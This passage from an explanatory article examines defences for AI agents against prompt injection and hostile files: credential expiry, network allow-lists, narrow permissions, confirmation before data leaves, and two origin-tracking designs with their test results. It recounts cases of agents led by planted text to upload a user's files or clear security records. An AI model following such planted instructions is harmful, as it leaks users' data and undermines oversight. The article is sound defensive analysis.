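When the work does require a credential, it can be a short-lived one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. In the interview theft that Mitiga describes, a credential that expired after an hour would have given the attackers at most an hour of access, though they could do a lot of damage in that time.

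Withholding credentials doesn't protect documents, photographs or source code on the same computer. It also doesn't help if a hidden program stays on the machine and records the candidate typing a password later. The key to a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't expire, so the candidate should keep it off that computer.

The drawback of temporary credentials is mostly inconvenience, since people have to sign in more often and someone has to set up the credentials. Large companies often have systems for this, but a job seeker with one laptop probably doesn't.

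#### Restricting network access

Limits on network access can stop a theft even after the agent has opened a file of passwords, and they keep a hostile program from fetching further instructions. They don't prevent damage inside the computer, such as deleted or altered files.

Most projects need some network access, if only to download components, so the usual compromise is a list of approved destinations. An outsider reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder had led Claude Cowork to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The list didn't prevent this because the upload went to Anthropic's own service, which was approved because the product can't work without it. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking which account a request belonged to. It now thinks of each approved destination as permission to use everything that destination offers,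 which seems the right way to judge how long such a list should be.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two other reasons why lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites can forward a visitor somewhere else, so the data may not end up at the first address. Strict lists also block many harmless sites, and the resulting warnings train people to click past them.

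Blocking the connection only after installation may be too late for the candidate, because in Imankulov's case installation would have started the backdoor.

#### Narrow permissions

An agent can often do its job with much less than the user's full access. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder with permission only to read, or to read and write but not delete. The six agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Anthropic points out that a company can use an agent much more widely if the agent can read a database but not change it.

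Narrow permissions limit the damage to what the task involves, but that may still be considerable. An agent with access to only one client's accounts can leak those accounts. Broad permissions allow damage beyond the task. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. When someone asks it to install an update and also clear the security records, it does both because its permissions cover both.

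The operating system also has to apply the limit to any program the agent starts. If only the agent's own tools are read-only, that program may still be able to change any file the user can.

Somebody has to work out in advance which permissions each task needs, and mistakes stop legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting permissions only for a single task and revoking them immediately afterwards. It notes that this would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, which are among the most useful things agents do.

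#### Confirmation before data leaves

ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url for when the model has already been fooled. It tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

For links, OpenAI checks the address against a separate index of public web addresses, which it builds without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says this protects only against leaks through the address that the user would not notice. The page may still be false, hostile or deceptive.

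Asking the candidate to confirm a transfer is more informative than asking them to confirm an installation, because the recruiter probably hasn't explained why the candidate's cloud password should go to an unfamiliar address. The six agencies recommend human approval before data leaves the network, and say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

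A check on links that the agent opens helps less once the agent has started the recruiter's program, because the check doesn't cover what a separate program sends. A network limit around the whole environment can cover that program too. Confirmations, like other approval prompts, work much better for rare transfers than for an agent that sends messages all day.

### Two designs that enforce origin outside the model

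Some researchers want to stop untrusted text from steering an agent, without relying on the model to recognise it. Two designs from 2026 do this for agents that use websites. Both track where each part of a page came from and use ordinary software to enforce limits based on that origin, so text cannot override them.

#### Untrusted content masking

Nikolić and colleagues published a method called untrusted content masking in July. A website's owner labels the parts of each page they can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. Software replaces those parts with placeholders before the agent sees the page, and the agent plans its actions using only what remains.

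If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it sends a question about that part to a second, isolated model. The second model reads the text but can reply only with yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list. A comment telling the agent to visit a hostile site can't reach it, because the reply can't contain a sentence. When a task requires text, such as a contributor's name, the user has to approve the text before the agent sees it.

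The guarantee is that an attacker can't instruct the agent through hidden text, however cleverly it is written, but this depends on an honest site owner and correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labelled one hostile element as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded. They needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of three large websites. They also tested whether a model could label a page from its structure, with all the text removed. It found every untrusted part on Reddit but missed some on Booking.com and GitLab, a site for sharing software projects.

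False answers can still get through. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the second model about each one in turn, and an attacker's project name might trick that model into wrongly answering "yes". The agent would then invite the colleague to the attacker's project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

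#### INTACT

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) proposes INTACT and criticises masking because it depends on labels. Web pages often include scripts from other companies that add and change content after the page loads, so the owner can't label everything beforehand. If a model supplies the labels, the protection again depends on a model's judgement. Iqbal found that standard browser records attributed 58.7% of this third-party content to the site itself, across 1,270 real pages.

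INTACT records which script created or changed each element of a page, such as a button or a paragraph. It then shows the model one element at a time and asks whether the user's task requires doing anything with it. Text in one element therefore can't make the agent click another. The software around the model carries out a step only if that kind of element allows it, so a paragraph that isn't part of a link or button can never cause a click. The software also asks for the user's consent before acting on anything from a third party.

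Iqbal assumed that an attacker can persuade the model of anything, and tested INTACT by instructing the model to obey planted text. INTACT also depends on the website being honest, and it doesn't cover attacks that span several pages.

#### What the tests found

| | Untrusted content masking | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without the design | 17% | 73.1% |
| Attacks that got through with it | 0% | 12.8%, each at most as a request for consent |
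| Effect on ordinary tasks | Little or no loss, if users can approve text | Lost function on 3.7% |
| Cost compared with an ordinary agent | 1.05 to 1.84 times on the researchers' own test sites | About 2.1 times |

The attack rates don't show which design is better, because the tests used different models and attacks. The masking tests covered only 12 attack goals, and the uncertainty ranges for the 17% and 6% figures overlap. The case for masking rests more on how it works than on those percentages.

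INTACT's 12.8% is the share of attacks that would have reached the user as a question. Many of these attacks involved a button labelled "Continue" that looked like the next step of a form, and a user might well have approved it. Iqbal didn't test how users would respond. But 979 of 1,091 ordinary tasks triggered no question, so users would have less reason to stop reading the questions they did get.

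The 3.7% is also uncertain. A model judged whether each plan suited its task, but nobody carried the plans out, and the model couldn't decide in about a third of cases. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan, compared with 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that running more of the steps in parallel would cut this to about 12.5.

### When nobody honest has labelled the material

Both designs assume the website's owner is honest. Nikolić and colleagues exclude sites that are themselves malicious, and Iqbal excludes attackers who control the site. That assumption fails for the candidate's folder, because the recruiter wrote or chose everything in it. Keeping the record of origin outside the model guards against false labels, but even an accurate record would show only that the whole folder came from the recruiter.

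The candidate, or the company that makes the agent, could treat the entire folder as untrusted. That takes no knowledge of the recruiter, but the agent could do very little. With masking, the agent could ask whether the project includes a payment feature, but couldn't repair code it isn't allowed to read. With a rule like INTACT's, every step would need the candidate's consent, which brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading. Neither design controls what a program does after it starts.

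The Frontier Model Forum mentions another design, CaMeL, that turns the user's command into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs, so untrusted data can't change the command unnoticed. CaMeL would have the same problem in the candidate's case, because the candidate's command is already the one the recruiter wants.

The accountant would benefit more. They can't vouch for the wording of the expense descriptions, but they know which column contains them and could have the software label that column as untrusted, which the method requires. An isolated model could then sort each description into one of ten categories without the main agent reading it. A planted instruction might still cause an expense to be put in the wrong category, but it couldn't make the agent send an email. Someone would have to adapt the method from web pages to spreadsheets.

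So these designs are most promising when the user wants information from the material, but a disposable environment is much more useful when the user wants to run it, as the candidate does.

### What the limits are worth

The invented inspection figures give a rough estimate of how much money a limit saves. In that example, 0.55% of the projects an agent cleared were hostile. Suppose every hostile program succeeds and takes everything within its reach. If the candidate runs cleared projects on a computer with $50,000 within reach, the expected loss is about $275 per project. It falls to about $1.10 in a disposable environment where a program can reach only $200, perhaps credit on a rented server.

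The same assumptions give figures for projects that no agent has inspected, of which 5% were hostile:

| | $50,000 within reach | $200 within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Not inspected | $2,500 | $10 |
| Inspected and cleared | $275 | $1.10 |

Here, the disposable environment alone works far better than inspection alone. The expected loss also rises less in the disposable environment as attackers get better at hiding their code. If inspection caught only half of the hostile projects, the expected loss would rise to about $1,350 on the candidate's own computer but only to about $5.40 in the disposable environment.

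Whether the environment is worth the trouble depends on what share of cleared projects are hostile. If the share is 0.55%, the environment saves about $274 per project, which would justify more than five hours of set-up for a candidate who values an hour at $50. If the share is only 0.01%, the saving would be about $5, which would justify six minutes. Nobody knows the real share, and it surely differs between a test from a well-known employer and one from a stranger on LinkedIn.

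The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Harm to other people.** The attackers also want access to employers' systems, so the candidate's own savings may be the smaller part of the loss.
- **Harm without a clear price.** Stolen identity documents can cause trouble for years, and attackers may use the candidate's name to deceive someone else.
- **The size of a single loss.** An average of $275 describes a small chance of losing $50,000, which many people couldn't afford.
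- **Partial success.** Some hostile programs fail or find only part of what is there, so the loss could also be smaller.
- **What happens afterwards.** The $200 figure no longer applies if the candidate moves the project to their own computer.

The first three make the case for a disposable environment stronger than the figures suggest. Partial success makes it somewhat weaker.

### When the work needs real access

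Many of the most useful jobs can't be done in an empty environment. An agent can't sort a client's expenses without seeing them, or repair a live service without access to it. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Anthropic says it would have rejected this outright a year earlier, and that the access made its developers more productive. As agents improve, withholding access means giving up more useful work.

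The six agencies are much more cautious. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend introducing agents in phases, increasing access and independence as people learn how the agent behaves, and reducing both after failures. The phased approach answers part of the objection, because it lets an organisation work up to useful levels of access.

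Increasing access in stages probably works better against an agent's own mistakes than against a patient attacker. An agent that often misreads instructions will do so during early, low-risk tasks. But a hidden program may do nothing noticeable for months, and the fake recruiters already spend days on ordinary conversation before sending anything harmful. A period without trouble is therefore a poor reason to give a stranger's material more access. It makes more sense to do so when the task needs it and someone has learned more about where the material came from.

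An interview test should work with invented data, so the candidate has little need to give the agent access to real accounts. The agent can first read the project and then run it in a disposable environment. If the company hires the candidate, it can provide a work computer and accounts after both sides have confirmed who they are. If a recruiter insists that the test needs the candidate's own wallet or cloud account, the candidate has good reason to stop.

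The colleague's file is harder to handle safely because the user may need to open it alongside the employer's real systems. The user can first let the agent read the file without permission to run anything, then give it access to one system for one task. This would reduce the damage from an infected file, but some of the employer's data would remain at risk until the work was finished.

### What the industry brief asks of each party

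The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility. It asks developers of the underlying models to anticipate how people will use them, assess the general risks, and help other companies build safeguards. It also asks them to keep working on defences against prompt injection, unsafe tools and the corruption of an agent's stored memory.

Most of the practical measures are for deployers, the organisations that offer agents to users. They should isolate the environments where agents run, give agents as little access as possible, check inputs and outputs, and watch for unusual behaviour. Where appropriate, they should keep records to help investigators after an incident. The brief also advises against relying on detection alone for security, and recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text can override.

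Users choose an agent's tasks and permissions, and the possible damage grows with those permissions. The brief therefore says users should understand the risks and be able to grant and withdraw access easily. It acknowledges that some users can judge risks better than others, and warns that approval requests which people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

This division makes sense for a company with a security team, but less so for the candidate, who has installed the agent on their own laptop and has nobody else to isolate it. The brief lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as attack routes, but not a user whom an attacker has deceived.

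The brief also says guidance should match what each party controls. By that standard, the company that makes the coding agent should do more than the candidate. For example, it could build in a disposable environment so the candidate doesn't have to know how to set one up.
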